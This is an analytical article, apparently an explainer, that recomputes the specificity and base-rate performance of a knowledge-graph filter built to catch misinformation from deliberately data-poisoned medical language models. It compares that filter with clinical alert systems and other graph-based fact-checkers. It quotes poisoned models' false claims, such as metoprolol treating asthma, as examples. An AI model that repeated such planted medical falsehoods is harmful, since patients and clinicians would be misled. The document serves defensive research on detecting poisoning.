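(It is a coincidence that the recall of UMLS on triples equals the headline recall of BIOS on passages.)

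The higher recall with UMLS doesn't count in its favour, because it comes from the gaps in that graph, which held only about 11% of the true relations. About 72% of the passages in this test were harmful, so a filter that flagged every passage would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 72%. The precision with UMLS was 72.1%, which means that looking claims up in it barely helped the filter distinguish harmful passages from harmless ones.

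The triple figures for the two graphs are harder to compare than the passage figures. They imply that about 70% of the triples were harmful with BIOS but only about 54% with UMLS, so the team may not have used the same triples for both. For the passages, both rows imply a harmful share of 71% to 72%.

UMLS is the larger of the two graphs, so the comparison is a reason not to choose a graph by its size. It is weaker evidence of how good BIOS is. The team tested no third graph, so their results don't show which false alarms come from gaps in BIOS and which come from bad matching or faulty extraction.

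### Simulated triples and the "manual" test

In a test that nearly isolates the lookup, the team skipped GPT-4 and fed the filter 100,000 simulated triples. The filter reached an F1 score of 99.3%, with 100.0% precision and 98.8% recall.

The test's design almost guaranteed this, since the true claims came directly from the graph and the false ones were shuffled triples that the graph didn't contain.

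The test did not check whether claims were medically true, so a graph full of errors could score just as well. If BIOS wrongly contained "metoprolol, may treat, asthma", the test would have counted that claim as true and the filter would have been right to accept it. A shuffled triple that happened to describe a real treatment missing from BIOS would have counted as harmful, and rejecting it would have improved the filter's score.

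Even under these conditions, 1.2% of the false triples passed the lookup, or about 600 triples if half of the sample was false, as the figures suggest. The supplement contains no explanation for them.

The gap between 99.3% here and 80.5% on triples from real passages roughly measures the combined effect of everything the simulation leaves out: GPT-4's extraction errors, wording that differs from the graph's, true claims that the graph lacks, and disputable labels. It doesn't show how much each contributes.

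A set of results labelled "Manual" might help, but the label is unclear. The supplement describes only two ways of obtaining triples, GPT-4 and the simulation, yet its results include this third row. If it means that people extracted the claims by hand, better extraction helped moderately on triples, where precision rose from 79.7% to 83.3% and recall from 81.3% to 82.8%. (The F1 score printed beside these is also 83.3%, although they work out to 83.0%.)

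On passages, the manual row has a precision of 80.9% and a recall of 93.0%, both barely above the automatic filter's, but its accuracy is much higher, at 85.5% against 78.1%. These figures are consistent only if about half of the passages in the manual test were harmful, compared with 71% in the automatic one. Keeping the same precision with a larger share of harmless passages is a substantial improvement, because the filter wrongly flagged only about 22% of them, while the automatic version flagged more than half.

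Careful extraction by people or an easier set of passages might account for this. The passage rows also sit under the heading "Ground Truth", so "Manual" and "Auto" could refer to who labelled the passages and not to who extracted the triples. If so, the 91.9% recall would rest on labels that software assigned, and the 93.0% on labels from people. The heading may just be a mistake, because the team also uses it for the comparison of BIOS and UMLS. Until someone clarifies the row, readers can't use it to tell how much of the filter's error comes from GPT-4.

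### Comparisons that are missing

For the most useful comparison, the team replaced the graph lookup with GPT-4, which had to judge each extracted triple "true" or "false" from its own training. Both methods used triples from the same extraction step, so any difference in their scores would show what the graph adds.

The supplement contains the prompts for this comparison but no scores. If GPT-4 did much worse than BIOS, performance alone would be a reason to use the graph. If it did as well, the remaining arguments for the graph would be that people can inspect its entries and that its verdicts are repeatable. The instruction to answer "false" in doubtful cases makes the outcome hard to guess, because it would tend to raise GPT-4's recall and lower its precision, much as missing triples do for the graph.

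The filter's speed is also hard to assess, because NYU Langone says the screening happens "in near-real time" but the supplement gives no timings. The lookup is small, so the delay would come mainly from sending each passage to GPT-4 and waiting for the triples.

No independent team appears to have repeated the detection experiment, although a record of the paper at Mount Sinai, a New York medical school, lists 148 citations in the Scopus database. A replication would need the labelled passages, the reduced version of BIOS and the rule for turning verdicts on triples into a verdict on a passage. Ideally, it would also use a different model to write the passages, since the published scores all come from small models that the filter's developers poisoned themselves.

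Kowatek reports that Alber thinks the filter would be more of a temporary patch than a full solution, and that he wants "well-designed, randomised controlled trials" to be the standard before such systems reach patients. Such a trial could measure whether patients or clinicians make fewer mistakes with the filter than without it, which recall and precision on stored text don't measure.

### The remedies that failed

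An output filter would be less necessary if a simpler remedy worked. The team tried a cautionary prompt, retrieval of research abstracts and further training, and none helped significantly. The details of these tests show that they are only weak evidence against the simpler remedies.

The first two tests used the 4-billion-parameter model trained on data with 0.001% poisoned tokens. For retrieval, the researchers embedded 23,474,386 PubMed abstracts with MedCPT and compared them all with each prompt. They then placed the closest abstract in front of the prompt and let the model continue.

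The prompts were openings such as a vaccine's name followed by "dangers" or "may cause". The abstract closest to such a phrase may well be a report of side effects, which wouldn't necessarily stop the model from making a false claim about them. The size of the test is unclear, because the supplement mentions 30 prompts in one place and 20 completions in another.

People rated the responses as in the main experiments, and the team compared the rates with a one-tailed z-test for proportions. This test asks whether the harm rate with the remedy, p₂, is lower than the rate without it, p₁, by more than chance would explain:

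z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of responses in the two groups, and p is the harm rate across both groups combined. At the usual 5% threshold, z must exceed 1.645.

Suppose each group had 30 responses and about 7% of the poisoned model's, or two, were harmful, in line with TechSpot's figure. A remedy that eliminated both would give z ≈ 1.44, which is not significant. Even if six of the 30 were harmful and the remedy cut them to two, z would be only about 1.52. The team doesn't report the harm rates for any of the remedies or how many responses they rated for each, so the real test may have been more sensitive. But if it was anywhere near this size, it could have failed to detect a remedy that worked very well.

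The researchers tested further training on a harder case, a model with 0.1% poisoned tokens, a hundred times the share in the other two tests. They trained this model for ten passes through MedQuAD, the collection of 16,407 medical questions and answers, in batches of 64. That is roughly 2,600 updates, after 100,000 updates of poisoned pre-training on far larger batches. MedQuAD covers medicine broadly, so few of its answers are likely to have directly contradicted the planted claims about vaccines.

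Alber and colleagues call these analyses "rudimentary" and acknowledge that results may differ for instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests.

The team adds that, according to other studies, training on human or automated preferences cannot eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models make even without poisoning. That is a much stricter standard than the team set for its own remedies, which only had to reduce harm. A remedy that leaves many false statements could still be worth using, alone or with a filter. The experiments didn't test a remedy together with a filter. They also scored the remedies by how often the model wrote something harmful but the filter by how much harmful text it flagged, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

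## What the reported precision and recall mean in use

A hospital considering the filter would want to know how often it flags a harmless answer. The measure for this is specificity, which the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* doesn't list. It does list accuracy, which is enough to calculate specificity when combined with the reported precision and recall. The figures below that are derived from the published ones don't appear in Alber and colleagues' report.

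### Recovering the specificity

Let p be the base rate in the test, A the accuracy, P the precision and R the recall. The filter catches a share Rp of all passages and misses (1 − R)p. Each correct flag comes with (1 − P)/P false alarms on average, so false alarms make up Rp(1/P − 1) of all passages. Misses and false alarms are the only kinds of error, so together they equal 1 − A:

1 − A = (1 − R)p + Rp(1/P − 1)

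Solving for p gives

p = (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R)

For whole passages, this is 0.219 / (1 + 0.919/0.803 − 1.838), or about 71%. Scaled to 1,000 passages, the test looked like this:

| | Harmful passages | Harmless passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flagged | 657 | 161 | 818 |
| Filter let through | 58 | 124 | 182 |
| Total | 715 | 285 | 1,000 |

The specificity is 124 out of 285, or about 44%. The filter flagged more than half of the harmless passages.

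The calculation assumes that "positive" means harmful and that each row of the published tables comes from a single set of counts rather than, say, an average over topics. The team calls the harmful triples positives in the supplement, which supports the first assumption. The UMLS results provide a check on both. The same calculation gives the UMLS filter a specificity of about 10% on triples, which agrees within rounding with the team's separate statement that UMLS captured about 11% of the true relations.

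Rounding in the published figures moves the 44% by about a point either way, but sampling error matters more. If the test used 1,000 passages, as Hackaday reported, about 285 were harmless, which gives a margin of roughly ±6 points.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, misreports the filter's precision as 81.3%, which is its recall on single triples. Using that number as the precision in the formula would give a specificity of 37%. The mistake is clearly the review's, because a precision of 81.3% doesn't fit the F1 score printed beside it.

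### Compared with flagging everything

A program that flagged every passage without reading it would have a recall of 100% and a precision of p, so its F1 score would be

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

which is about 83% for the passages in this test. The table compares this baseline with the filter:

| Test | Base rate | Specificity | Filter's F1 score | F1 score if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
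| Passages, automatic | 71% | 44% | 85.7% | 83% |
| Passages, manual | 50% | 78% | 86.5% | 67% |
| Passages, UMLS | 72% | 8% | 81.8% | 83% |
| Triples, automatic | 70% | 52% | 80.5% | 82% |
| Triples, manual | 66% | 68% | 83.3% | 79% |
| Triples, UMLS | 54% | 10% | 68.9% | 71% |

With MedCPT as the embedding model, the filter's F1 score is only two or three points higher than flagging everything would achieve on passages, and about two points lower on triples. With either of the other two embedding models the team tried, the passage score also drops below that baseline.

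This is partly a fault of the F1 score. When seven passages in ten are harmful, flagging everything gets an F1 score that is hard to beat. The filter still did better than chance. It flagged 82% of passages and caught 92% of the harmful ones, while flagging 82% at random would have caught about 82% of them. Its accuracy was also about seven points higher than if it had flagged everything.

The filter looks much better in the manual passage row, where its F1 score is almost 20 points above the baseline. But that row's different base rate suggests a different sample or different labels, so it would be wrong to credit the whole gain in specificity to manual extraction. The same caution applies to comparing the UMLS triple row with its neighbours.

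### When harmful answers are rare

Nobody would knowingly deploy a medical assistant that gave harmful answers 71% of the time. A more realistic figure might be 7%, roughly the rate TechSpot and Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* gives for the vaccine model with 0.001% poisoned tokens. A good commercial model might do far better, so 1% is also worth trying.

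If recall and specificity stay the same, the precision at a new base rate b is

P(b) = Rb / [Rb + (1 − S)(1 − b)]

where S is the specificity. At 7%, this is

0.919 × 0.07 / (0.919 × 0.07 + 0.564 × 0.93) ≈ 0.11

so about one flag in nine would be right, and the filter would flag 59% of all answers. The next table gives the counts for 1,000 answers, first with the specificity from the automatic row and then with the one from the manual row (and its recall of 93.0%).

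| Base rate | Specificity | Answers flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Harmful answers missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 44% | 589 | 64 | 525 | 6 | 11% |
| 1% | 44% | 568 | 9 | 559 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 7% | 78% | 270 | 65 | 205 | 5 | 24% |
| 1% | 78% | 227 | 9 | 218 | 1 | 4% |

The filter flags 92% of harmful answers and 56% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is harmful by only 0.92/0.56, or about 1.6. If 7% of answers are harmful, a flag raises the odds from about 1:13 to about 1:8.

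An unflagged answer is more informative than a flagged one. At the 7% base rate, the filter lets through 411 answers, of which about six, or 1.4%, are harmful. A reader who saw only those answers would face a fifth of the original risk but would miss most of the harmless answers.

At the same recall, the filter would need a specificity of about 93% at the 7% base rate and 99% at the 1% base rate for half of its flags to be correct. Accepting a lower recall is one way to get closer to those figures. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, a review of methods for preventing dangerous drug combinations, describes the same trade-off in prescribing alerts, where higher sensitivity often lowers specificity and clinicians become desensitized to the warnings.

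Whether the New York team's exact-match rule is worth using depends on how common harmful triples are. In the test, most of the extra flags it raised were right, but it lowered the specificity on triples from about 63% to 52%. If only 7% of triples were harmful, the rule would catch five more harmful triples per 1,000 checked and add about 106 false alarms, so a team designing the filter for everyday use might well have left it out.

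These projections are not forecasts, because recall and specificity can change with the model. A better model would make fewer of the trivial errors that probably caused some of the filter's false alarms in the test, so measured specificity would be higher. But a modern assistant's mistakes may be subtler than those of a small poisoned model, which could lower recall. Its much longer answers create a separate problem.

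### Answers with ten claims

On single triples, the filter wrongly rejected about 48% of the harmless ones. If it flags an answer whenever one triple fails, and the failures are independent, an answer with ten true claims gets through with probability

0.516¹⁰ ≈ 0.0013

or about once in 750 answers. Even with the 68% specificity from the manual triple row, only about 2% of such answers would get through.

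A flag then barely distinguishes harmful answers from correct ones, because the filter would flag 99.87% of answers whose ten claims were all true and 99.95% of answers with nine true claims and one harmful one. A more lenient rule that flagged an answer only when at least six of its ten triples failed would still flag about a third of the entirely correct answers.

The weakest assumption here is that claims fail independently. If the graph has no entry for a drug, every claim about that drug may fail together, which would concentrate the failures in fewer answers. In the extreme case, where all ten claims pass or fail together, the filter would flag 48% of correct answers. The actual rate is between 48% and nearly 100%, and nobody has published a test on long answers that would narrow that range.

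If a filter rejects an answer whenever any claim fails, it can reject only about 1% of true claims and still let through 90% of correct ten-claim answers.

Showing the reader the individual triples would reduce the problem, since a doctor could look at only the failed claims. But if one claim in ten were harmful, each answer would have about five failed claims, and more than four of them would be true.

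### Blocking, warning or review

How serious these errors are depends on what happens to a flagged answer. The software could withhold it, show it with a warning, or hold it until a person has checked it.

Blocking flagged answers makes full use of the filter's recall because readers can't ignore a withheld answer. At the 7% base rate, it would stop 64 of 70 harmful answers along with 525 harmless ones, or about eight harmless answers for each harmful one. Blocking is therefore worthwhile if showing a harmful answer does more than about eight times as much damage as withholding a harmless one. At the 1% base rate, the threshold is about 60 times. Some medical falsehoods would easily exceed even that, but others wouldn't, and the filter can't distinguish a fatal claim from a trivial one because it doesn't measure severity.

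Showing a warning instead of blocking flagged answers keeps the harmless ones available but leaves the decision to the reader. Review by a clinician should be more accurate than either, if the clinician has time. At the 7% base rate, the filter would flag 589 of every 1,000 answers, of which 64 would be harmful. Reviewing all 589 would take about five hours at 30 seconds each, or nearly 20 hours at two minutes each. At a 1% base rate, the clinician would read about 62 flagged answers for each harmful one.

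A hospital in Shanghai has used all three approaches on prescriptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a year of outpatient and emergency prescriptions at the Eye & ENT Hospital of Fudan University. A rule-based program checked each one against package inserts, guidelines and past prescriptions, and flagged 123,914 of about 2.56 million, or 4.8%. Some flags produced only a reminder, others were warnings that required the doctor to revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and the strictest blocked the prescription until the doctor changed it.

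| Type of flag | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory revision | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The hospital didn't assign these levels at random, and presumably reserved the mandatory level for the clearest errors, which doctors would have been more willing to correct anyway. But the choice of errors alone can't easily explain a gap between 1% and 54%, which suggests that warnings work much better when ignoring them takes some effort.

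Human review played a small part. When a pharmacist was online, the system sent them the doctor's written reason for ignoring a warning, and issued the prescription if they didn't reply within 30 seconds. Pharmacists reviewed 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions, about 1.1%, and the time limit ran out on 295 of those. They disapproved in 220 cases, and doctors accepted the decision in 160 of them. That system flagged one prescription in twenty, while the medical filter, on the figures above, would flag more than half of all answers.

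One category in the hospital's results also resembles the filter's "may treat" lookup. In 40,674 cases the program flagged a drug as unsuitable for the recorded indication, and only 1.7% of those prescriptions were stopped. Many may have been reasonable uses missing from the rules, or the hospital may have assigned most of these flags the weakest level. Tang and colleagues don't separate the two explanations.

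The number of flags can also change abruptly when someone edits the reference. In April 2024 the pharmacists revised the dosage rule for mometasone furoate, a children's nasal spray. Flags for it had numbered between two and four a month, but rose to 3,022 in May, more than a quarter of that month's total.

### Overridden drug-interaction alerts

The largest body of evidence on how clinicians treat such warnings comes from drug-interaction alerts. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software checks it against the patient's other drugs in a database of known interactions and shows a warning if it finds a match. The doctor can usually override the warning. Like the filter, these alerts rely on a lookup in a medical knowledge base, and they share its main weakness, which is that they often lack the context that would make a warning useful.

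*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a peer-reviewed meta-analysis of 16 studies, found that physicians overrode 90% of alerts (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). The override rate varied between studies far more than chance would explain (I², the share of variation due to real differences between studies, was 100%), so the average is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, reported a lower rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

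A doctor may override a correct alert because she already knows about the interaction and plans to monitor the patient, so a 90% override rate doesn't mean that 90% of alerts were false alarms. Few studies check whether overrides were appropriate. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that ten reported override rates but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found estimates of inappropriate overrides from 3.2% to over 90%, a range too wide to be of much use.

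Two hospital studies suggest that most overrides do little harm, and that the problem with alerts is mainly that they are often irrelevant to the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists at a German university hospital checked 647 alerts, nearly all of which the software had rated severe. The content was correct in 82.7% of them, close to the filter's published precision, but only 105 of the 647 (about 16%) were relevant to the patient. For example, the blood-pressure drugs candesartan and spironolactone can together raise potassium to dangerous levels, but the pharmacists judged that alert irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. A graph lookup has the same limitation, because it checks a claim without any information about the patient.

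The other study, *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, covered 38,409 alerts of the most severe kind at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and thought only 3.2% of those called for a recommendation to the doctor. One combination of blood thinners accounted for almost half of the alerts.

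*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to dismiss alerts automatically, including the true ones. At the 7% base rate, if doctors dismissed 90% of the filter's 589 warnings without looking closely, they would heed only about six of the 64 correct ones. If they examined every warning and judged each one perfectly, they would still dismiss the 89% that are false alarms. A hospital that tracked only how often doctors dismissed warnings could hardly tell these two situations apart. It would have to check a sample of the dismissed warnings.

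Reviews also disagree about how much the alerts achieve. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing, and that seven of the ten that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. The studies covered many kinds of alert, and counting favourable studies doesn't show how large the benefits were. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) considered only controlled studies of interaction alerts, and found eight. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but didn't significantly reduce adverse interactions. The odds ratio was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 1.34, so the data are compatible with either a substantial benefit or some harm. Interaction checking is much older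 than the graph filter, but after decades of trials the review found only 43,413 patients in controlled studies of it.

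## Knowledge graphs as fact-checkers of ordinary language models

Other teams have built graph-based checkers to catch the ordinary mistakes of unpoisoned language models. Unlike the New York filter, these checkers don't automatically reject a claim when the graph has no matching triple, so they show what a more lenient design can do.

In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested one such program, FAITH. It scores each claim from −1 to 1 instead of judging it true or false, and it doesn't need a correct answer for comparison.

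### How FAITH finds its evidence

FAITH extracts claims with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the GPT-4 used in the New York filter. GPT-4o is prompted to list the medical concepts in an answer and then the relations between them, with five clinician-written examples as a guide. Over several rounds, it is prompted again to find claims it missed. It also reviews its list critically to remove claims the answer doesn't make. The New York filter prompts GPT-4 for only a few confident triples, so FAITH probably checks more of each answer. On two collections of biomedical text, the extra rounds mainly raised recall, while the critical review improved precision.

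The extraction method can change the result even if the later steps stay the same. *MedScore* (2025), which describes another system for checking medical answers, reports that its method extracts up to three times as many valid facts as existing methods. Its factuality scores varied significantly with the extraction method, the reference texts and the language model used for checking.

FAITH then links each concept to UMLS, the US collection of medical vocabularies. UMLS gives every name for a concept the same code, so "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) lead to the same entry. If FAITH can't find a code for one of the concepts in a claim, it marks the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score.

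For the remaining claims, the program looks for the shortest path between the two concepts. The version of UMLS in the study has 3.4 million concepts and over 23 million relations, or about seven relations per concept. With that many links, most pairs of concepts probably have some path between them, if only through a very general concept, so FAITH has to estimate how much support a path gives.

### The scoring formula

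The score starts from the meaning of the relations. Suppose the claim's relation is r and the path consists of n relations, r₁ to rₙ. FAITH turns their names into embeddings and averages the similarity between each relation on the path and the claim's own:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(rᵢ, r)

Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The program then divides S by a penalty for indirect or weak connections:

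W = S / [ Σᵢ e^(α·PR(cᵢ)) / u(rᵢ, r) + 1 / u(rₙ, r) ]

The sum runs over the intermediate concepts, so it has n − 1 terms and disappears when there is a direct edge. The other symbols are:

- cᵢ, the concept that the path reaches after relation rᵢ
- PR(cᵢ), the concept's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the graph, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages
- α, a constant that Zhou and colleagues set to 100
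- u(rᵢ, r), which measures how closely two kinds of relation go together in the graph, based on how often they meet at the same concepts

For W to stay between −1 and 1, u presumably can't exceed 1. Each extra step then adds at least 1 to the penalty, so a longer path is weaker evidence.

The claim "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes" illustrates the scoring, using invented numbers. If the graph has the direct edge "may treat", with a similarity of 0.9 and a u of 0.8, the penalty is 1/0.8 and the score is 0.72. If that edge is missing, the shortest path might run from metformin through "blood glucose" to type 2 diabetes. Its two relations have similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 to "treats", which average 0.4, and both have a u of 0.5. The table compares these two routes with a third through a much more central concept.

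| Route | Average similarity S | Penalty | Score W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edge | 0.9 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 0.72 |
| Through "blood glucose" (PageRank 0.0001) | 0.4 | 1.01/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4.02 | 0.10 |
| Through a very general concept (PageRank 0.01) | 0.4 | 2.72/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 7.44 | 0.05 |

The New York filter would accept the claim in the first case and reject it in the other two. FAITH gives the claim a low but positive score.

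The PageRank penalty probably matters only for a few concepts. PageRanks usually add up to 1, so the average for 3.4 million concepts is about 0.0000003. A concept's PageRank must be roughly 3,000 times the average before its part of the penalty grows by 10%.

An answer's overall score is the average of its claim scores, which can hide one dangerous claim. If nine claims score 0.7 and a dangerous one scores −0.2, the answer scores 0.61. That is higher than the score of an answer with ten harmless claims that score 0.6 each because the graph connects their concepts less directly. FAITH keeps the individual scores, so a program that checked the lowest one would avoid this problem.

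### How well the scores match clinicians' judgments

Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 clinicians in the UK, each with at least five years of practice. Each clinician rated five answers from 1 to 5 on factuality, relevance, potential harm and overall quality. The answers covered 16 questions from a medical exam set and came from GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 or the official key. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, the highest of any automatic measure in the study. BLEU-4, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, had a correlation of 0.081.

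The sample was small, since sixteen questions with three possible sources give at most 48 different answers. At that size, the 95% confidence interval around 0.696 runs from about 0.51 to 0.82, and answers to the same question aren't fully independent.

The mix of sources is a more serious problem. The clinicians rated the official answers highest, GPT-4o's second and Llama 3.1's lowest. If FAITH ranked the three sources in the same order, that alone would produce some correlation with the clinicians' ratings, even if FAITH were poor at picking out the bad answers from one model. A hospital would be using one model, so it would need FAITH to pick out that model's bad answers. The same doubt applies to the finding that FAITH gave five language models significantly different average scores on four sets of questions.

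A test of single claims is more relevant to a filter. When a clinician rated an answer below 5 for factuality, the clinician also marked its most inaccurate claim. FAITH found these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 83.6% of the answers, the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest. This result is more impressive if the answers contained many claims, because a random ranking of ten claims would put the marked one in the bottom five half the time.

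FAITH's precision of 0.65 isn't comparable with the New York filter's 80.3%. FAITH's test counted only the worst claim as an error, so FAITH may have lost precision by selecting a different claim that was also wrong.

The team also used FAITH to decide which of GPT-4o's answers to MedQA questions to withhold, rejecting the 5% to 50% with the lowest scores. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, and by more than when the team rejected the answers GPT-4o was least certain about. This is good evidence that FAITH scores contain information about whether answers are correct that the model's own uncertainty doesn't. The average FAITH score of the remaining answers also rose, as it must when the lowest scores are removed.

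FAITH's scores also had a correlation of 0.61 with experts' ratings of 345 machine-written summaries of clinical trials, and they separated true from false claims in two collections of 750 and 300 medical statements. Paraphrasing an answer ten times hardly changed its score, with a standard deviation of about 1.4% of the average. This stability would help detect a falsehood that a model restates in different words, provided the original score is right.

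Zhou and colleagues used the low-scoring claims to study GPT-4o's weaknesses. Nearly half of the errors that FAITH identified concerned the signs and features of diseases. Some of these may be gaps in UMLS rather than mistakes by GPT-4o, because a true claim also gets a low score if the graph connects its concepts only through a long path.

### Other graphs and damaged graphs

Replacing UMLS with PrimeKG or OGBL-biokg, two other biomedical graphs, changed FAITH's performance but not the ranking of the language models. A ranking is easier to preserve than verdicts on single claims because each model's score averages many answers, so some errors cancel out.

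They also damaged UMLS at random in three ways: deleting 20% of the relations, deleting 20% of the concepts, and adding 20% more relations that were false. They report that performance fell when they deleted concepts or added false relations, and conclude that a graph checker needs a high-quality graph.

The three tests differed in severity. When a relation is deleted, its two concepts often stay connected through other concepts. Deleting a concept also removes all its relations, so losing 20% of concepts leaves only about 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of relations, and about the same share of claims with both concepts still in the graph. FAITH would mark the other 36% of claims as unverifiable.

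The false relations do a different kind of damage by creating shortcuts between concepts that have little to do with each other. Twenty percent of 23 million is 4.6 million new edges, but 3.4 million concepts form nearly six trillion pairs, so the new edges would almost never join the two concepts in a given claim. The test therefore measures FAITH's tolerance for scattered errors, not its resistance to someone who deliberately adds the one relation needed to support a false claim.

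### Why UMLS worked for FAITH

UMLS worked badly in the New York filter mainly because that filter requires a direct edge with the right relation, and UMLS had very few of those. FAITH can use other kinds of relation as partial evidence, and it sets aside claims it can't link. It also benefits from UMLS's greatest strength, connecting different names for the same concept.

FAITH's search could help in cases like appendicitis and appendectomy. Alber and colleagues found no path between the two, perhaps because they considered only certain relations or directions. If FAITH's search can go from the disease to the appendix and from there to the operation, it will find a path and give a small positive score to the claim that appendectomy treats appendicitis.

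But this path would support several claims roughly equally well. Its relations would describe where the disease occurs and where the surgeon operates, and neither is much closer in meaning to "treats" than to "causes" or "does not treat". A path through the appendix shows that the two concepts are related, but it hardly helps to decide which statement about them is true. FAITH avoids rejecting the correct claim here, but may well give its denial a similar score.

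The two teams also measured success differently, so their results don't show that path search solved the problem with UMLS. Alber and colleagues counted how many passages the filter classified correctly. Zhou and colleagues mainly reported correlations, average scores and the effect of removing the worst answers. A score can do well on these measures and still flag many harmless answers at any cut-off that catches most harmful ones. The results for FAITH don't include a specificity for harmful answers, the number that would allow a direct comparison.

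### Can relation names separate "treats" from "is contraindicated in"?

An "indication" and a "contraindication" can each join a drug and a disease directly, so path length can't distinguish them. Zhou and colleagues added relation similarity to the formula to separate them, but there are good reasons to doubt that it does so reliably.

Embedding models learn from the contexts in which words appear, and the two phrases appear in much the same contexts, between a drug name and a disease name. The New York filter had similar trouble with negations. FAITH gives a contradicted claim a negative score only if the average similarity along the path is negative, which rarely happens between two short medical phrases on related subjects.

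The poisoned model's claim that metoprolol can treat asthma makes a good test. Metoprolol belongs to a class of drugs that can narrow the airways, so a graph may record asthma as a contraindication. The New York filter should still reject the claim, but FAITH would find the direct contraindication edge. If its similarity to "treats" were 0.6 and u were 0.8 (again invented numbers), the false claim would score

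0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

This is almost five times the score of the true metformin claim when only the two-step path supports it.

The u term could make this worse. "Treats" and "is contraindicated in" both link drugs to diseases, so they often involve the same concepts and would count as closely related under u.

FAITH did separate true from false claims in the two collections of medical statements, so its scores are somewhat informative. But many false claims may involve concepts with little connection, and path length would catch those without using relation names. None of the main experiments separately tests claims that reverse a relation between closely connected concepts. Such a test would be easy to build by rewriting known contraindications as treatments.

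A list of incompatible relations, like the one the New York team wrote and then left out, would be a simpler remedy. FAITH could then count a contraindication edge between a drug and a disease as evidence against the claim that the drug treats the disease.

### Telling a wrong claim from a gap

KGARevion, an earlier system for answering medical questions (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024), has an explicit rule for deciding whether a claim failed because it is wrong or because the graph is incomplete. A language model first writes triples that might help answer a question. A second version of the model reviews them, and the system tries to revise those that fail. It then answers from the triples that remain.

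The reviewer is a language model that the team fine-tuned to judge triples from the graph as true or false. It also receives embeddings of the concepts and relations from a method called TransE, which arranges the numbers so that the embedding of the first concept plus that of the relation lands close to the embedding of the second concept:

e(origin) + e(relation) ≈ e(target)

This gives the reviewer some basis for judging a triple that isn't in the graph, because a true but unrecorded fact may fit the same pattern as the recorded ones.

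The rule then works as follows:

- If both concepts are in the graph and the reviewer answers "false", the claim is wrong and the system removes it.
- If either concept is missing from the graph, the system treats the failure as a gap and keeps the claim.

In the terms used for the New York filter, KGARevion applies an open-world rule to missing concepts. When the concepts are known but the relation between them is missing, it relies on the reviewer's judgment, so it can still reject a true claim.

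Reviewing the triples without the revision step raised average accuracy across seven sets of multiple-choice questions from 48.2% to 51.7% with Llama 3, and from 49.4% to 52.7% with Llama 3.1. These figures measure whether the final answers were right, so they don't show how many true and false triples the reviewer rejected. The gain from the whole system was smaller for a stronger model, at 2% for GPT-4-Turbo compared with 6% to 7% for the Llama models.

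Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ReGraM*, reran KGARevion on Llama 3.1 as a baseline for their own method and got worse results. On the six question sets in both papers' main comparisons, accuracy was 7 to 11 percentage points lower than Su and colleagues reported for one round of revision. On MedQA, the rerun scored 51.7%, below the 56.3% that Su and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 without a graph. Lee and colleagues stood to benefit from a weak baseline, but the gap is large enough to suggest that KGARevion's benefit depends on details of the set-up.

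How often the gap rule matters depends on the subject. Lee and colleagues found that PrimeKG, which KGARevion also uses, covered 68% of the material in questions about drugs but only 16% in questions about diseases and symptoms. A system that keeps every claim with a missing concept could therefore check drug claims fairly often but symptom claims rarely. Their five subject areas show little sign of the pattern they suggest, that higher coverage generally goes with fewer inconsistencies. The area with the highest coverage, 84%, had the second-worst inconsistency score.

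### Combining a graph with retrieved text

*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) deals with gaps in the knowledge graph by adding a second source of evidence. The program checks answers from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives passages from a search (here of PubMed) along with the question. It extracts triples from the answer and compares each one with the passages and the graph.

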